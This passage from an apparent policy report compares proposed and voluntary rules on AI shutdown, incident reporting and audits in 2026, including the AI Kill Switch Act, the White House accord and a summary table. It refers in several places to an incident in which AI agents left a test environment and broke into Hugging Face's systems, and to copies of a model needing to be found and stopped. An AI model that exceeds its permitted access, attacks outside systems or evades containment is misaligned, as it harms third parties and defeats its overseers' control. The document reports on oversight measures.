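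The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would also require an operator under such an order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. The department would verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The bill would therefore make three of OpenAI's emergency steps legal requirements: stopping the model, keeping the evidence and notifying people. But the operator would have to notify only the system's operators and users, so a company in Hugging Face's position, attacked by a model it was not using, might not be told. The bill also exempts the incident reports from freedom-of-information laws.

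The bill might not have applied to the July break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began inside a test with an unreleased model. A lawyer could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in, which helps explain the exclusion. However, the sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill only after OpenAI had admitted its part.

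The bill, which would mainly protect outsiders, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

A separate Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would let the companies decide whether to use the switch. On 16 September Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it quickly. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul feared such an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software.

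**The White House accord.** Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed this voluntary agreement with President Trump in September. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The original text gave no deadlines, but the White House announced several on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for those controls should be in place, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

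The controls respond fairly directly to the summer's incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Achieving this would protect outsiders, as well as developers whose own agents might attack their networks. But hiring auditors only begins the process, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

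| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Secure | Report | Outside audit | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework that covers unreleased weights | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | Both |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but tied to binding law | Protect weights from insiders and non-state attackers | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Independent evaluation of models, with exceptions | Both |
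| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Keep the ability to shut down | 15 days | Government check after a shutdown order | Mainly outsiders |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December | Minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No deadline announced | Hire an auditor by 31 December | Both |

All the reporting deadlines in the table are too long to help during an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which the agents largely completed within hours. A report five or 15 days later may help other companies prepare, but only a direct warning from the developer could reach the victim in time.

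Congress may also change what states can require of AI developers. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter rules, but Broadband Breakfast found that no new bill text had followed.

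An audit of a company's controls might not explain why its models misbehaved. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder reports that METR thinks these researchers need to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. METR took part in the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents, which covered events only up to 13 July and so could not assess the reforms. An auditor hired by the end of December could begin with the shutdown tools that OpenAI was still building in August, and test whether staff can now find and stop every copy of a model within half an hour.
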